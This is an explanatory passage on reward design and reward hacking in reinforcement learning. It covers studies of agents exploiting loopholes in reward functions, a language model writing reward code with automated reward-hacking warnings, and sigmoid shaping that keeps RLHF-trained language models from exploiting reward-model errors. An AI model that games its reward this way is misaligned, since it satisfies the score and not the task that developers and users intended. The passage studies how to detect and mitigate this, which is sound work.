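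Changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, almost completely changed the ranking. The correlation between rankings was 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two learning rates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Chance differences would also have lowered these correlations, because there were only ten agents for each reward function.

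The differences for some individual reward functions were too large for chance to explain. Booth and colleagues retested [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] with 1,000 runs per setting. The agents avoided hunger on 43 to 51 of the 200 steps in an average episode at a discount factor of 0.8, and on 2 to 10 at 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Across 107 reward functions, the correlations between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, so good behaviour from one learner is weak evidence that a repair will work for another. A poor result in these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a reward function has a loophole, since a correct reward function can also be hard to learn from.

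#### How experts designed rewards for the game

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with research or advanced course experience an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, algorithm and settings, and tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. Almost all (97%) used shaped rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure.

For 83% of participants, the final reward function had the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 47% had one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. Many participants had judged how good each situation was in isolation, without considering how the rewards would add up.

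One participant chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst. Each number looked sensible, but together they created a loophole in which the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. If the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty, it earns at most 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

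Participants also abandoned better reward functions. Twenty-two of them tried several and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, meaning that a reward function suits the learner used to develop it but not others. All their evidence comes from one simple game, so the rates could be quite different in other tasks.

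#### Two kinds of acceptable tuning

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task. A designer may also change the true reward if an agent's behaviour reveals something about what the task should measure, as long as the change reflects only this new understanding.

Repairing a loophole can easily fit the second case. A designer who watches a car brake harshly may realise that comfort matters and add it to the objective. Its weight should depend on how much passengers mind harsh braking. If the designer doubles the weight because this agent learns faster that way, the change belongs in the shaping reward. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward function twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

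### Repairs written by a language model

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) automated the cycle of watching and patching by having a language model write reward functions as short programs and then debug them. The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5.

A language model writes a first version of the reward function from a description of the task. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and software checks the results against fixed rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, the software warns that the agent may be collecting added rewards without doing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The language model receives the function's code, the results and any warning, and writes a new version. After up to three rounds,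 a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

One early program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. If finishing earns 1, fifty steps in a circle earn as much, and the agent can keep walking to earn more.

The tasks included nine grid games, and the table gives average success rates over ten runs for four of them. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

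| Task | No added reward | First version | After refinement | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward. The improvement in DoorKey and KeyCorridor was large, but the warnings may not have caused much of it, because the language model also received a general list of common mistakes in reward design during refinement. Refinement reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor with only the numerical results, and 87.6% and 70.7% with the list but no specific warnings.

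Wang and colleagues then gave the model the list of common mistakes before it wrote the first version. Across three language models and these two tasks, the average change from the first version to the refined one ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another method had the model write two programs, then two revisions of the one that did better in a trial, and kept the best program. On average, it did at least as well as diagnosis with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes and giving it several attempts.

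The warnings could also do harm. On simulated running tasks with no definition of success, the software recorded a success rate of zero, so it reported reward hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one based on the trend in the return, which stopped the false alarms but didn't produce a reliable improvement.

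A rule that flags high reward with low success can find only blatant loopholes. It would not flag the car that completes every lap in 63 seconds. The programs also don't guarantee policy invariance, so a repair that raises the success rate may still leave the agent performing below its best.

### Transforming a learned score

Research on language models has a third use for the phrase "reward shaping". Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use its score as the reward for a language model. At high scores, the reward model becomes less reliable, and the language model may find bad answers that it scores very highly. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, reduce the incentive to find such answers by transforming the score:

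new reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r is the score of the new answer, and r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 3 higher gets about 0.95, and one that scores 20 higher gets almost exactly 1. The result can also be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer.

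Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with the original score and with several alternatives. After one pass through the training data, another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. The model trained on the original score won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on the sigmoid reward won 70.8%. The model trained on a reward clipped to within one standard deviation of the average won 0%, so limiting the reward was not enough on its own.

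These figures come from the end of the training pass, when training on the original score had already badly degraded the model's performance. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does much less to improve the best model saved during training. It mainly keeps performance high for longer, so the developer doesn't need to stop training at exactly the right time. Another model, Qwen3-4B, showed no obvious collapse with either reward.

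The transformation doesn't change how single answers to a prompt rank, because the sigmoid σ always rises with the score. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 above the reference and an exploit scores 20 above it. The exploit still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 17 to about 0.05. Training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and a small penalty can now outweigh that lead. If the exploit's penalty is 0.5 larger than the honest answer's, the exploit still comes out far ahead under the original score (19.5 to 3) but falls behind under the new reward (0.50 to 0.95).

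Even without that penalty, the transformation can change which policy ranks higher when a policy's scores vary. Suppose one policy always scores 2 above the reference, while another matches the reference half the time and scores 6 above it the other half. The second has the higher average score, 3 compared with 2. After the transformation, its average is (0.50 + 0.998)/2 ≈ 0.75, while the first policy's is 0.88.

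Below the reference, the effect reverses. A policy that always scores −2 gets a reward of 0.12, but one that scores −6 or 0 with equal probability averages 0.25, even though its average score is lower. The sigmoid therefore favours consistent scores above the reference and variable scores below it. This can change which policy is best when no available policy always gives the top-scoring answer, so the sigmoid does not guarantee policy invariance in general.

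Even the order of single outcomes is preserved only because the reward model scores each answer once, at the end. In a task with rewards at many steps, transforming each reward separately can reverse the order of whole trajectories. For example, one reward of 10 exceeds five rewards of 1, but capping each reward at 1 changes the totals to 1 and 5.
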